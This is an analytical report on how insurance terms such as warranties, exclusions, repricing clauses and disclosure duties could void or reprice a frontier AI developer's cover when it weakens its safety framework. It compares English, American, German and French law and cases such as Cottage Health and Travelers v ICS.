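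A 2025 paper by Trout, who works at the AI insurer AIUC, compares insurers' record on cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. It relies partly on loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Insurers usually aim for 40 to 60 percent, and a ratio above 90 percent suggests that they charged too little or had an unexpectedly bad year. Trout thinks foresight matters most, concluding that insurers price "known unknowns" competently but fail badly with "unknown unknowns", the risks they never considered.

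Trout's clearest example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which affected both life insurers and business-interruption insurers. Life insurers had modeled epidemics for years and came through fairly well. Business-interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily, including on some policies that they wrongly believed excluded pandemics. Nuclear insurers also did well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about fifty times as often as a government report had, and later experience supported the insurers' estimate.

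The evidence from cyber insurance is weaker than it looks. Trout cites American cyber insurers' loss ratio of only 32.4 percent in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, but that figure leaves out claims like Merck's, which went to property insurers. Trout also attributes the jump in cyber losses in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, and so counts it as an unknown unknown. But the growth of ransomware, which insurers already knew about, explains at least part of the jump.

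Insurers excluded the year-2000 bug because they could see it coming, down to the date, so foresight doesn't always lead to cover. CMS Law-Now's *The year 2000 problem* (1999) contrasted the bug with asbestosis because the bug was foreseeable, and added that many businesses could prevent the damage themselves. Trout makes the narrower claim that insurers price catastrophes well when they knowingly cover them. The evidence for this has a selection problem, because insurers tend to refuse the foreseen risks they can't price, and a refused risk produces no loss ratio. Nuclear and cyber insurers also priced only part of the catastrophic risk, since Trout acknowledges that policy limits protected nuclear insurers from the worst losses and that exclusions and limits helped keep cyber insurance profitable.

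Unpredictable law did more damage to insurers in the pollution and asbestos cases. Insurers had known about pollution since at least 1973, but they had not predicted Superfund or how judges would interpret their policies. A frontier developer's insurer faces a similar problem, because no court has yet decided what a developer owes after the kind of catastrophe its safety framework describes.

Government action brought cover back fastest, but the federal terrorism program gives customers little reason to be more careful. Insurers pay nothing in advance for the federal share, so an insurer with well-protected customers gets no discount on it. CSIS's proposed federal backstop for AI would have the same weakness if Congress copied the terrorism program. It could restore a developer's cover whether or not the developer had kept its safeguards, unless Congress made keeping them a condition. The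 government also supported the nuclear industry's replacement for excluded cover, which involved much closer inspection.

### Did exclusions make anyone safer?

An exclusion removes moral hazard by leaving the customer with the whole loss, and it can also serve as a warning. Kowatch suggested that clearer year-2000 exclusions might alert businesses to how urgent the problem was. In Britain, the head of the government-funded Taskforce 2000 used the insurers' announcement to frighten companies into action, comparing them to people in a burning building whose safety ladders were being kicked away.

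Like Berkley's AI exclusion, though, the year-2000 exclusions made no allowance for careful customers. American insurance agents complained in 1997 that a business could reprogram its computers, suffer a loss anyway, and have no cover. Some state regulators agreed. The Kansas Insurance Department's *Year 2000 Exclusion Endorsements* (1998) told insurers to judge each customer individually and not to apply the exclusion to any customer that had demonstrated compliance with year-2000 criteria. It also urged them to sell limited cover back for a reasonable premium. Schulte (1999), in *Year 2000 (Y2K) Coverage and Endorsements*, gave insurers in Missouri similar advice and warned them against adding exclusions partway through a policy.

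The Kansas rule made the exclusion work somewhat like an adherence condition, because a business that fixed its computers could keep its insurance. Some replacement cover also encouraged repairs. For a small policy from the American Association of Insurance Services, which offered between $10,000 and $250,000 of cover, insurers were advised to verify the customer's repair program first, and customers that had hired an outside consultant paid less. ISO's own form for selling back the excluded cover, however, required no precautions.

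This is the best historical evidence that exclusions can make firms safer, but it is only suggestive. Businesses had strong reasons to repair their computers whatever their insurers did, since their payrolls and factories might stop. Banking regulators were taking formal action against slow banks as early as November 1997, and by April 1999 the Securities and Exchange Commission had begun proceedings against 46 companies that failed to file their readiness reports on time. The exclusions also came late. GAO's guide for federal agencies, which GAO considered useful for private companies too, recommended finishing repairs by August 1998, only four months after ISO's planned start date. On that schedule, a company whose policy renewed that autumn would have finished its repairs before it saw the exclusion.

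The calm in Britain and America at the start of 2000 doesn't show that the Y2K exclusions worked either, because countries that seemed badly prepared also appear to have done well. The accounting firm KPMG counted 67 significant failures worldwide in the first week of the year. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". Forecasters may have misjudged how much other countries depended on computers, or missed repairs made in the last two months of 1999. I know of no study that compares repairs at companies with and without the exclusion.

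The other cases add little evidence. Insurers introduced the absolute pollution exclusion six years after Superfund had made pollution very expensive, so it is hard to separate the exclusion's effects from the law's. The owner of an office tower could do little to prevent a terrorist attack, whatever the terms of its insurance.

A frontier developer is in a less favorable position than a company with old computers was in 1998. That company would itself have suffered from a failure, knew the date when one might occur, and could test whether a program handled the year 2000. If a developer's model helps someone make a weapon, most of the harm falls on other people, and whether the developer's safeguards were adequate is a matter of judgment. A state could still adapt the Kansas rule and forbid insurers to apply an AI exclusion to a developer that had shown it followed its framework, but the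 rule would have to cover the surplus lines insurers that a frontier developer is likely to use.

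## Which policy terms could void or reprice cover when a safety policy is weakened?

Insurers have tied cover to precautions for centuries, and most of the terms they could apply to an AI developer predate computers. These terms differ in how much a developer would lose by dropping a safeguard, and in whether they apply only when the safeguard is related to the harm.

In the earlier example, the developer had a $5 million retention and a $50 million limit, so its insurer would pay $27 million of the $32 million bill for an attack on a hospital group. Suppose its insurance policy runs for the calendar year and requires it to keep to the safety framework in force at signing. Under that framework, before each release, outside testers must try to get the model to break into a replica of a hospital's network. On March 1 the developer deletes this requirement. On April 1 it releases a model that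 nobody has tested in this way. In June criminals use the model to attack the hospitals.

### The terms an insurer could use

A warranty is a promise in the insurance policy that something is or will stay true. Here the developer would promise to run the hacking test before every release. Traditionally, breaking a warranty ends all cover from that moment, including cover for claims unrelated to the test.

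A condition precedent is something that the insured must do, or that must be true, before the insurer has to pay. Insurers often attach one to individual claims, so a developer that fails to meet it loses the claim but keeps the policy. Calling a term a condition precedent does not settle whether it is one, according to *Insurance Act 2015 changes to conditions precedent*, a guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons. If a court decides that the term is an ordinary condition, the insurer has to pay the claim and can only sue the insured for damages, which are usually small.

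Unlike the AI exclusions that insurers have been filing, an exclusion for failure to maintain safeguards applies only when the customer has let a precaution lapse, and usually only to losses connected with the lapse. The developer could lose its cover for the hospital attack and still be covered if a visitor slips in the lobby.

A cancellation right lets the insurer end the policy early by giving notice. It takes effect only if the insurer learns of the deletion and chooses to cancel. If the insurer finds out on March 15 and gives 30 days' notice, cover ends in mid-April, and the developer has none when the criminals strike in June. Cancelling a claims-made policy can also end cover for harm that has already happened, because the victims may not have sued yet.

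American states often restrict an insurer's right to cancel a commercial policy partway through its term, though many of these rules do not bind surplus lines insurers. California's insurance code permits cancellation when a business fails to carry out reasonable loss-control measures that it accepted as a condition of getting the policy, if the failure materially increases the risk. This could apply to an AI developer that deletes a safety test it had agreed to run as a condition of cover.

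A repricing term keeps the policy alive but changes the premium, the retention or the limit when the developer drops the test.

### The strict rule

The classic English case on warranties is De Hahn v Hartley (1786). A shipowner warranted that a ship would leave Liverpool with at least 50 hands. It left with 46 and picked up six more in Anglesey a few hours later. The enemy captured the ship much later in the voyage, when the early shortage of sailors could hardly have mattered, but the underwriter still owed nothing. Lord Mansfield's rule was that with a warranty "the contract does not exist unless it is literally complied with", and the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania repeated those words in 1810. In a Scottish case of 1788, reproduced on BAILII, it was "of no consequence" whether the breach had affected the voyage.

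Britain's *Marine Insurance Act, 1906* turned the rule into statute. The insured had to comply exactly with a warranty, even if it made no difference to the risk. A breach freed the insurer from all liability from that date, even if the insured corrected it before the loss. Courts applied these provisions to every type of insurance, as the Scottish Law Commission explained in its review. Canada still has a version for ships and cargo in its *Marine Insurance Act* (1993).

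Under the strict rule, the developer's insurer keeps its $27 million even if the hacking test would have missed the criminals' method, and even if the developer restored the test in May. The insurer would also owe nothing for a visitor who slipped in the lobby in July.

In *Bank of Nova Scotia v Hellenic Mutual War Risks Association (Bermuda) Ltd*, usually called The Good Luck after the ship involved, the House of Lords held that cover ended automatically when the shipowner broke a warranty. A bank had lent money against the ship, relying on her war insurance, and lent more after the breach. The insurer, a mutual, had argued that cover lasted until the mutual chose to end it. Because the mutual had failed to warn the bank, it was liable for at least some of the money the bank had lent, according to an account in i-law. A cloud company that required a developer to carry insurance could be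 in the bank's position, relying on cover that had ended automatically months earlier.

### Britain's reform

In the *Insurance Act 2015*, which took effect in August 2016, Parliament abolished the rule that a breach of warranty automatically discharged the insurer from liability. Gurses (2018) describes some consequences of the old rule as "draconian". Under section 10, a breach only suspends cover, which resumes once the insured has remedied the breach.

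The insurer still owes nothing for a loss that occurs during the suspension or is "attributable to something happening" during it. The second condition matters a lot for AI because a developer may release a model long before anyone misuses it. If the developer restores the hacking test in May but applies it only to future models, the insurer would probably win a dispute over the June attack, because the attack stems from a release made while cover was suspended.

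The developer has a better case if it also tests the released model in May and fixes whatever the testers find. Where a warranty sets a deadline, the act treats late compliance as a remedy if the risk becomes essentially what both sides originally had in mind. The law firm CMS gives the example of an insured who fits a burglar alarm after the agreed date. "Before release" looks like such a deadline. But the insurer could still argue that the April release caused the loss, especially if the criminals had learned how to misuse the model before the fix. The government acknowledges in its explanatory notes to the act that some breaches cannot be remedied.

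Section 11 lets the insured keep its cover after a breach if it can show that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that actually occurred, in the circumstances in which it occurred. The explanatory notes give the example of a property owner who fits the wrong lock on a window and then suffers a flood, which the insurer should still pay for. The section can apply to conditions precedent and exclusions as well as warranties, so an insurer cannot avoid it just by renaming the term.

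If the developer had deleted a biological weapons test instead, the hospital attack would be like the flood. A hacking test that would have missed the criminals' method is a harder case. The developer has to prove that skipping the test could not have raised the risk of this attack, which is difficult when nobody ran the test. The insurer does not have to prove that the missing test caused the loss.

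A 2024 judgment, MOK Petro v Argo (published by The National Archives), shows why the wording of the promise matters. The buyer of a fuel cargo had warranted that surveyors would inspect the onshore pipelines and certify that they were clean. The surveyors inspected them but issued no certificate until years after the loss. The buyer argued that a missing certificate could not have let water into the fuel. Mrs Justice Dias said that section 11 concerns the effect of complying with the whole term, and that the whole term, which included the inspection, could reduce the risk of contamination. She had already rejected the buyer's claim on other grounds, so her ruling on this point did not decide the case.

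On that reasoning, an insurer does better with one broad promise to "keep to the framework". Following the whole framework would tend to reduce the risk of hacking losses, so a developer that deleted only a biology test could lose its cover for the hospital attack. If the policy listed each test as a separate term, the developer would probably keep that cover.

The insurer might also argue that the framework defines "the risk as a whole", since section 11 does not apply to terms that do. The standard example is a requirement not to use a vehicle commercially. Courts have said little about which terms qualify. Anderson's *Singapore High Court considers section 11 of the Insurance Act 2015* describes a 2025 judgment as the first to consider the question.

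Businesses can agree to give up the act's protection, but the policy has to make this clear. In MOK Petro, the policy stated that breaching a warranty would "in normal circumstances" void the insurance, but the judge treated this as a warning with no contractual effect. Quadrant Chambers' *The “F1”*, by the winning side's barristers, calls the wording "badly-drafted".

The closest English precedent for an adherence condition is *Lonham Group v Scotbeef*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2025. D&S Storage, a warehouse company, had liability insurance from Lonham on the condition that it kept trading on the standard terms it had declared and Lonham had approved. It failed to include those terms in its contract with Scotbeef, a customer whose meat spoiled in the warehouse. Browne Jacobson's *Representations warranties and conditions precedent Lonham Group v Scotbeef* puts the claim at £395,588.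 The court held that D&S had made a warranty about its future conduct and had broken it, so Lonham owed nothing.

Buckingham and Proctor, in *Court of Appeal landmark decision on the application of the Insurance Act*, report that the court considered D&S free to trade on any terms it liked, but covered only for contracts that met the policy's requirements. They represented the insurer, so their reading is partisan, but the result is clear. An insurer could use the same structure with a safety framework. The developer would declare the framework, the insurer would approve it, and the developer would be free to change it but would lose cover by doing so. Under the policy, a failure to use the approved terms was excused if D&S had taken all reasonable steps to use them. A developer that deliberately deleted a test could not rely on such an excuse. Scotbeef could not recover its loss from the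 insurer and, because D&S was insolvent, most likely could not recover it from D&S either.

### New York's rule

Section 3106 of New York's insurance law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Warranty defined; effect of breach* (2014), lets a breach of warranty defeat a claim only if the breach "materially increases the risk" of a loss that the policy covers. Its definition of a warranty includes conditions precedent that concern the risk. Marine insurance is largely exempt.

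Under the rule, a policyholder can still lose cover by breaching a warranty. The Commercial Division Blog (2015) describes a restaurant whose policy required its fire and burglar alarms to be "fully operational". The restaurant had not set the alarm, and the insurer won. In another case, published by FindLaw, a property owner had promised to keep a building locked. The insurer used fire department reports to show that squatters were living there and that leaving the building open had materially increased the risk.

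The developer's insurer would need similar evidence, such as records of the hacking test catching dangerous behavior in earlier models. With those records, the insurer could probably win even if the test would have missed this particular attack, because the statute requires only that the breach raised the risk, not that it caused the loss.

If a developer deletes a biology test, the effect on its cover depends on how the policy defines the losses it insures. If the policy specifies distinct kinds of loss, section 3106 protects the developer's cover for the kinds that the breach did not affect. If it simply covers "harm caused by the developer's models", the insurer could argue that the deletion increased the risk of a covered loss, and refuse the hospital claim too. A developer's lawyer would therefore want biological and cyber harms listed separately.

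The New York statute has no express rule about breaches that the insured has fixed. If the developer tested and repaired the model in May, the developer would argue that the model was no riskier in June than the insurer had agreed to cover. Other states have different rules. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, breach of an immaterial provision does not void a policy unless the policy states that it will.

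### The Cottage Health exclusion

A dispute over a Californian hospital network's insurance provides a modern example of such a term. Cottage Health System had a cyber policy with a $10 million limit from Columbia Casualty, a subsidiary of the insurer CNA. In late 2013, the records of about 32,500 patients became visible on the internet. Patients sued, and Columbia paid $4.125 million to settle but reserved the right to reclaim it. Columbia sought repayment, along with more than $1 million in legal and response costs, in Columbia Casualty Company's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016).

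Columbia's policy excluded any loss "in any way involving" a failure to "continuously implement the procedures and risk controls" in Cottage's application. Cottage had said on a questionnaire that it replaced factory default settings and installed security patches within 30 days. Columbia alleged that factory settings had let anyone into the server without a password, and that some of the software was so old that no patches existed for it. Columbia also sought rescission, a separate remedy, on the ground that Cottage's answers had been false from the start.

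An insurer could use the 2013 wording, including its exceptions, for an AI developer almost unchanged. If the developer attached its framework to its application, the safeguards in it would become "procedures and risk controls" that it had to keep up all year. Under one exception, the exclusion did not apply if an employee got around a control through negligence, or deliberately but without Cottage's permission. The developer would therefore keep its cover if an engineer skipped the hacking test without permission, but could lose it if its leadership decided to delete the test. Another exception let Cottage replace a control with one "at least as effective".

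The same policy contained a warranty that the insured would maintain the same controls "as a condition precedent to coverage". This gave Columbia a second argument, which did not expressly require a link between the lapse and the loss. If the developer's missing test would not have caught the attack, the exclusion might fail because the loss did not obviously involve the deletion. The insurer would then rely on the warranty.

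No court seems to have ruled on this wording in the case. A judge dismissed Columbia's first suit in July 2015 because the policy required the parties to try mediation or arbitration first, and Business Insurance noted that the ruling did not address the exclusion. Mediation failed, and Columbia sued again in 2016. Sistrunk (2017) reported in *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told* that the federal court paused that suit because of a parallel case in state court, and that Columbia appealed. The appeal was still pending in September 2017, according to Mealey's. The case is useful as an example of how the exclusion was drafted, but it gives little evidence of how a court would treat it.

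The law firm Farella Braun + Martel calls these terms "Mistake Exclusions" and objects that liability insurance is supposed to cover the insured's mistakes. In *New Case Highlights Deep Hole in Cyber Insurance Policies*, the firm says it had hoped customers would insist on removing them. The objection is strong when a hospital forgets to change a setting, but much weaker when a company's leaders knowingly drop a safeguard they had described to the insurer.

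Applied to the hospital attack, the rules produce these results:

| Rule | The test would have caught the attack | The test would have missed it | The developer deleted a biology test instead | The developer tested and fixed the model in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 act | Insurer wins | Insurer wins | Insurer wins | Insurer wins |
| UK 2015 act | Insurer wins | Insurer probably wins | Developer wins if the policy lists tests separately; otherwise doubtful | Open to dispute |
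| New York, section 3106 | Insurer wins if it can show that the test reduces risk | Insurer probably wins on the same evidence | Developer wins if the policy separates kinds of loss | Unsettled |
| Cottage-style exclusion alone | Insurer probably wins | Developer probably wins | Developer wins | Developer probably wins |

### Changing the price

If a developer deletes a testing requirement from its safety policy, repricing can raise its premium even in a year without any harm, whereas voiding cover costs it nothing unless someone misuses the untested model.

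Ship insurers have long done something similar. A shipowner who wants to sail into a war zone outside the policy's normal limits can often tell the insurer and pay an additional premium. If the parties agreed to arrange an extra premium but never settled the amount, the 1906 act requires the insured to pay a reasonable one.

Suppose the developer's insurance policy raises the annual premium from $2 million to $3 million if the developer deletes the hacking test from its safety policy. A deletion on March 1 would cost the developer about $840,000 in extra premium for the rest of the year. If the test costs less than that, the developer has a reason to keep it. The same increase would give the developer little reason to keep a monitoring system that costs $20 million.

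A higher retention has no effect until there is a claim. If the deletion raises the retention from $5 million to $15 million, the developer pays $15 million of the $32 million hospital bill and the insurer pays $17 million. If the deletion instead cuts the limit from $50 million to $20 million and the retention stays at $5 million, the developer pays $12 million and the insurer pays $20 million. The lower limit would change nothing for a loss below $25 million.

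English law may treat these variants differently. Section 11 stops an insurer from using an irrelevant breach to "exclude, limit or discharge" its liability. A higher retention or a lower limit reduces what the insurer pays, so a developer could probably invoke the section against either. An additional premium looks safer for the insurer because it does not reduce the insurer's liability.

The parties would also have to decide who sets the new price. If they leave it to negotiation, the developer can threaten to move to another insurer. Agreeing on a price schedule at signing avoids this, but the insurer then has to price each safeguard in advance with almost no loss data.

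### Freeze the framework, approve changes or name the safeguards?

An insurance policy that freezes a developer's safety framework as it stood at signing has to adopt the safeguards and leave out the developer's power to change them. Otherwise, the frozen copy preserves any permission to lower safeguards, such as OpenAI's 2025 clause on less careful rivals, and the developer could still weaken its safeguards without breaching the insurance policy.

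Freezing the framework's wording also leaves its vague promises in place. Courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favor, and they are especially reluctant to let it take away cover. An English court decided that a trawler owner's warranty that a skipper and a crew member would be aboard "at all times" did not apply while the trawler was tied up at the quay. In MOK Petro the judge took "clean" pipelines to mean pipelines whose residues would not harm the cargo, and was inclined to require only the inspection steps usual in the industry. A court could read an AI insurer's demand for "adequate testing" in the same way, though the AI industry has far fewer settled practices to refer to. The insurer could reply that the developer wrote the framework and should bear its ambiguities. That argument has some force, but the insurer chose to rely on the developer's words.

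Freezing also penalizes improvements, and many revisions are mixed. Suppose the developer deletes the hacking test but begins monitoring every customer for signs of an attack, which might reduce the overall risk. Cottage's exception for replacements "at least as effective" would allow this change if the monitoring counted as a replacement, but the two safeguards do different jobs, since the test comes before release and the monitoring after it. The insurer and the developer could each find an expert to support their side. American courts generally expect the insured to prove that an exception to an exclusion applies, so the developer would probably lose if the evidence were inconclusive.

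If the policy requires the insurer's consent, the two sides have that argument before any harm occurs. D&S's insurer did roughly this with trading terms. But Anthropic revised its policy five times in 2026, and an insurer that took a month over each request could hold up urgent fixes. A sensible version would require only notice when the developer tightens its rules, and consent when it removes or loosens a safeguard. Consenting also has drawbacks for the insurer. Once it has approved a weakening, it can hardly refuse a claim because of it, and the developer can tell the public that its insurer saw no problem.

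Naming a few measurable safeguards avoids most of the ambiguity. For the hacking test, the clause might read:

> The developer will have an outside team run the test in Schedule A on each model before releasing it, and will send the insurer the result within 14 days. The developer may substitute another test if the evaluator named in Schedule B certifies that it is at least as effective. If the developer releases a model without either test, the retention for any hacking attack that uses the model is $15 million instead of $5 million, and the developer pays an extra $100,000 for each month or part of a month, until it has run the test and corrected any failure.

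Under this clause, the developer pays $15 million of the hospital bill and $300,000 in extra premium after the June attack. If it runs the test and fixes the model in May, it pays the ordinary $5 million retention and $200,000 in extra premium. Deleting a biology test would not affect the hospital claim.

A short list leaves the developer free to weaken anything not on it. The developer could, for example, keep running the hacking test while loosening its rules on when to stop training a dangerous model, which depend on judgment and are very hard to put in a schedule. The insurer's best option is probably to name the tests it can check and require its consent before the developer loosens anything else, though a court may not enforce the second, vaguer requirement.

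## What must a developer tell its insurer, and what follows if it misleads?

A developer that misled its insurer when buying a policy can lose its cover even if it never breaks the policy's terms. Insurers usually can't examine an unreleased model, so they rely heavily on a frontier developer's own account when setting the price. Buyers therefore have some legal duty to be honest, but countries differ considerably on how strict that duty is and whether it continues after signing. Whether it continues matters most for safety frameworks, because one that was accurate at signing can be out of date within months.

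### What the developer must disclose

Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, a business in the UK must give the insurer a "fair presentation of the risk" before they sign the contract. It must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer that it needs to ask further questions. A circumstance is material if it "would influence the judgement of a prudent insurer" deciding whether to take the risk, and on what terms.

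An AI developer probably has to disclose tests suggesting that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, a decision by its leadership to overrule its safety advisers, and a draft framework that removes a safeguard. One of the examples in the *Insurance Act 2015* is any particular concern that led the business to seek insurance, so a developer that buys more cover because a new model alarmed its staff should disclose that concern. It also can't just send thousands of pages of test logs. The act's explanatory notes say the duty to be clear is aimed partly at such "data dumps".

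Statements of fact must be substantially correct, which leaves room for small errors. Suppose a developer told its insurer that it evaluated its models every three months, but had once finished a round three days late, as Anthropic did. A prudent insurer would hardly care, so the statement would probably count as substantially correct, whereas the old rule on warranties was much stricter.

A developer's statements about what it expects or believes only have to be made in good faith, and a safety framework is mostly promises about the future. If a developer says in December that outsiders will run a hacking test before every release, means it, and drops the test in March, it has not misled its insurer. It would have misled the insurer if its leaders had already decided in December to drop the test. Disclosure rules can catch a developer that is already departing from its framework when it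 buys insurance, but they don't stop a developer from changing its mind later.

In the United States the rules vary by state. In many states, an applicant that answers the insurer's questions honestly need not volunteer more, but it may not deliberately conceal something it knows is important. Illinois's statute, *Misrepresentations and false warranties*, lets a false statement void a policy only if it appears in the policy, an attachment to it or the written application. The applicant must also have meant to deceive, or the statement must have materially affected the insurer's decision to accept the risk or the hazard the insurer took on. California's insurance code is closer to UK law. It requires each side to share the material facts that it knows and the other has no means of finding out, and it lets an insurer rescind the policy even if the concealment was unintentional.

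### Paying part of the claim

A British insurer that received an unfair presentation must first show that a fair one would have led it to refuse the business or to offer different terms. What it can do next depends on what those terms would have been, according to Schedule 1 to the act, *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*. If it would have charged more, it pays only a share of the claim:

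share of the claim paid = premium actually charged ÷ premium it would have charged

Suppose a developer pays $20 million for $300 million of cover, and carelessly fails to mention that its outside testers keep finding serious weaknesses. If the developer had disclosed this, the insurer would have charged $50 million. Criminals then use one of the developer's models in an attack, and the developer claims the full $300 million (leaving aside any retention). Because the developer paid only 40 percent of the premium the insurer would have charged, the insurer pays 40 percent of the claim, or $120 million, and the developer must cover the other $180 million.

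The insurer might also have changed other terms, and a court would then read those terms into the policy:

| What the insurer would have done | What it owes on the $300 million hacking claim |
|---|---|
| Charged $50 million | $120 million |
| Charged $50 million and set a limit of $200 million | $80 million |
| Charged the same but excluded hacking | Nothing, but the rest of the policy stands |
| Refused to insure the developer at all | Nothing; it may avoid the policy and must then return the $20 million |

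The last row is one of two situations in which the insurer may avoid the whole policy. The other is a deliberate or reckless breach, meaning that the developer knew its presentation was unfair or did not care whether it was. The insurer must prove that the breach was deliberate or reckless, but it can then refuse every claim and keep the premium, even if a fair presentation would have raised the price only slightly.

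The insurer can reduce its payment even if the missing information had nothing to do with the claim, according to *Insurance Act 2015 Proportionate Remedies* (2016), a guide by the insurance broker Marsh. If the developer had left out a problem with its biology tests, the insurer would still pay only $120 million on the hacking claim. This rule is harsher than section 11 of the same act, which often protects a policyholder that broke a term irrelevant to the loss.

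The insurer must prove the $50 million figure, as the law firm Kennedys explains in *Proportionate reduction remedies in EL/PL claims*. That would be hard, because an insurer of frontier developers has almost no comparable customers and can't point to its usual rates, as a warehouse insurer could. Its figure would be a guess made after the loss, and $180 million would depend on it. A price for each safeguard, agreed at signing, would be much better evidence.

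Under American law, an insurer usually either rescinds the whole policy or remains bound by all of it. The law firm Traub Lieberman describes an Illinois case in which an applicant for car insurance had not disclosed another vehicle. Disclosing it would have raised the premium by 35 percent, but the court refused rescission because the higher premium did not by itself prove a higher risk. Under the British formula, the insurer would have paid about 74 percent of a claim. A developer's insurer in Illinois would therefore want evidence that it would have refused the policy, or that the missing fact made a loss more likely.

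### Travelers v International Control Services

The best-known recent dispute over a misstated safeguard involves International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. In March 2022 its president signed an application for cyber insurance from Travelers, along with a statement about multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires proof of identity beyond a password. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), Travelers alleged that ICS claimed in its application materials to use MFA on email, remote access, servers and other systems.

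The $1 million policy began on April 4. In May, criminals attacked ICS with ransomware. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had used MFA only on its firewall, not on the server the criminals attacked. Travelers sued on July 6, saying it would never have issued the policy if it had known this. ICS had told Travelers that hackers used an administrator's username and password in a December 2020 attack, and that it had since improved its security, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

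Seven weeks later the two companies jointly asked the court to declare the policy "null and void, from its inception", and each agreed to pay its own costs. They also agreed that no cover would be available "to any person or entity" for past, present or future claims (Insurance Journal, 2022). If customers had sued ICS over stolen data, the policy would not have covered their claims.

The case shows that an insurer will sue over one signed statement about one safeguard, and can do so within weeks of an attack. It sets no precedent, because the parties settled before a judge decided whether ICS's answers were false or whether they mattered. ICS may have concluded that $1 million of cover wasn't worth the legal fees, but a developer with $300 million at stake would fight much harder.

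A dispute over a developer's safety statements would also leave more to argue about. Whether a server requires a second proof of identity is a question of fact, and whether an outside team tested a model before release is nearly as clear-cut. But a developer's statement that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, to use OpenAI's phrase, is mostly an opinion. An insurer would struggle to prove it false unless the developer's own staff had written that they didn't believe it.

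### Changes during the policy

In English law, the duty of fair presentation applies before the contract begins and again at each renewal, because a renewal counts as a new contract. Between renewals, it applies only when the parties vary the policy, and only to changes in the risk that are relevant to the variation. A developer that drops its hacking test in March need not tell its insurer until it renews the following January, unless it asks to change the policy before then, for example with a higher limit for a new model. American law also generally leaves reporting during the policy to the contract. An insurer that wants to learn of such changes sooner has to include a notice clause or a continuing warranty in the policy.

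Section 23 of Germany's Insurance Contract Act (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2007) bars a policyholder from increasing the insured risk without the insurer's consent. A policyholder that later realizes it has done so must tell the insurer promptly. *Precautionary Obligations (Insurance Contracts)*, an entry in the Max-EuP encyclopedia of European private law, describes such statutory duties as an exception found particularly in Germany and Austria. Most European systems leave precautions to the contract.

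Suppose the developer in the earlier hospital example had a German policy and had published its March decision to drop the hacking test. Publishing the decision would not count as getting the insurer's consent. If releasing the untested model in April materially increased the risk, the insurer could cancel immediately for an intentional or grossly negligent breach, or with a month's notice for an ordinarily negligent one. It could instead charge a premium that matches the new risk, or exclude the added risk from coverage.

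If the insurer did not know about the change until the attack, it could refuse the claim if the breach was intentional, or reduce it if the breach was grossly negligent. It would still have to pay to the extent that the missing test made no difference to the loss.

The insurer also loses its right to cancel a month after it learns that the risk has increased. If it learned of the untested release in early April and did nothing, it would have to pay for the June attack. This gives a developer a good reason to send the insurer a written report of any increased risk, because the report starts the one-month period.

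Not every lapse increases the risk in this sense. Section 27 disregards immaterial increases, and Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH, has held under a parallel Austrian rule that a breach of a precaution does not automatically qualify. A single late test probably wouldn't count, but permanently abandoning a test might. Intent is also hard to prove. A judgment published by Omnilex (2014) concerned a man who had parked a tractor in a barn that he knew still contained some hay and straw. Germany's Federal Court of Justice agreed that he knew the facts that raised the risk, but held that the lower court had concluded too quickly from this that he lost all cover.

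The statutory rules might never apply to a frontier developer, because German law lets the parties to large commercial policies agree on different ones. The statutory rules are more useful as a model for a contract.

Under French law, what a policyholder must disclose depends on what the insurer asked. La Médiation de l'Assurance, the French insurance ombudsman, quotes article L113-2 of the Insurance Code in *Fausse declaration intentionnelle* (2026). The article gives a policyholder 15 days to declare new circumstances that increase the risk or create new risks, and so make its earlier answers inaccurate or out of date. The insurer may then end the contract on ten days' notice or propose a new premium (French Business Law, *Article L113-4*). If the French insurer had asked whether outsiders tested every model, the developer would have to report that it had dropped the test. If the insurer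 had never asked about testing, the developer could argue that no earlier answer had become wrong.

Suppose the developer stops running the test without saying so and leaves the framework on its website unchanged. The German and French duties still apply, because they concern the risk rather than the document. But the insurer is less likely to find out, so the German one-month period may never start. In England and much of the United States, the developer has no general duty to disclose the change before renewal.

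A developer that has changed how it tests models without telling its insurer runs a serious risk at renewal. If it submits its old framework in December as a description of its current testing, it makes a false statement of fact. If its senior managers know this, the breach is deliberate, and a British insurer can avoid the new policy and keep the premium. The old policy remains valid. Claims-made policies cover claims made during the policy period, so a hospital that sues before the renewal could still be paid, while one that sues over the same attack two months later might find that no insurance covers its claim.

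### Do public safety reports count?

In Illinois, an insurer cannot void a policy over a false statement unless the statement appears in the policy, an attachment or the application. A false safety report that the developer published but did not include in any of these would not be enough. The insurer can avoid this problem by attaching the developer's safety framework and latest safety report to the application and having an officer sign that both are accurate. Otherwise, a false report might violate California's SB 53, which forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the developer could still keep its cover.

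British law is more flexible because it allows a fair presentation to consist of several documents. If the developer or its broker sends a report to the insurer, that report becomes part of the presentation. A report that was merely available online is less likely to count as a statement to the insurer.

Publishing a weakened framework can reduce what a developer has to tell its insurer. The developer need not volunteer what an insurer in that line of business "would reasonably be expected to know", and an insurer that specializes in frontier AI should probably know about a widely reported revision. But according to the explanatory notes, an underwriter's knowledge of a customer's industry may reasonably be limited, so a developer would be unwise to assume that its insurer has read its blog. The exception also does not excuse false statements.

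In Germany, a customer need not disclose anything the insurer did not ask about in writing, and an insurer cannot object to a false answer if it already knew the truth, according to CMS's *Insurance law and regulation in Germany*. An insurer that had read a developer's candid public report could therefore lose its right to object to a misleading application.

### Whose knowledge binds the company?

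Suppose the head of a developer's testing team knows that the outside testers skipped half their work, but the chief executive doesn't. UK law treats a company as knowing what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know. Senior managers are those with significant roles in deciding how the company runs its activities, which might include the head of testing. Even if the head of testing isn't one, the company still "ought to know" whatever a reasonable search would have revealed, and asking the testing team whether the tests took place seems an obvious part of that search.

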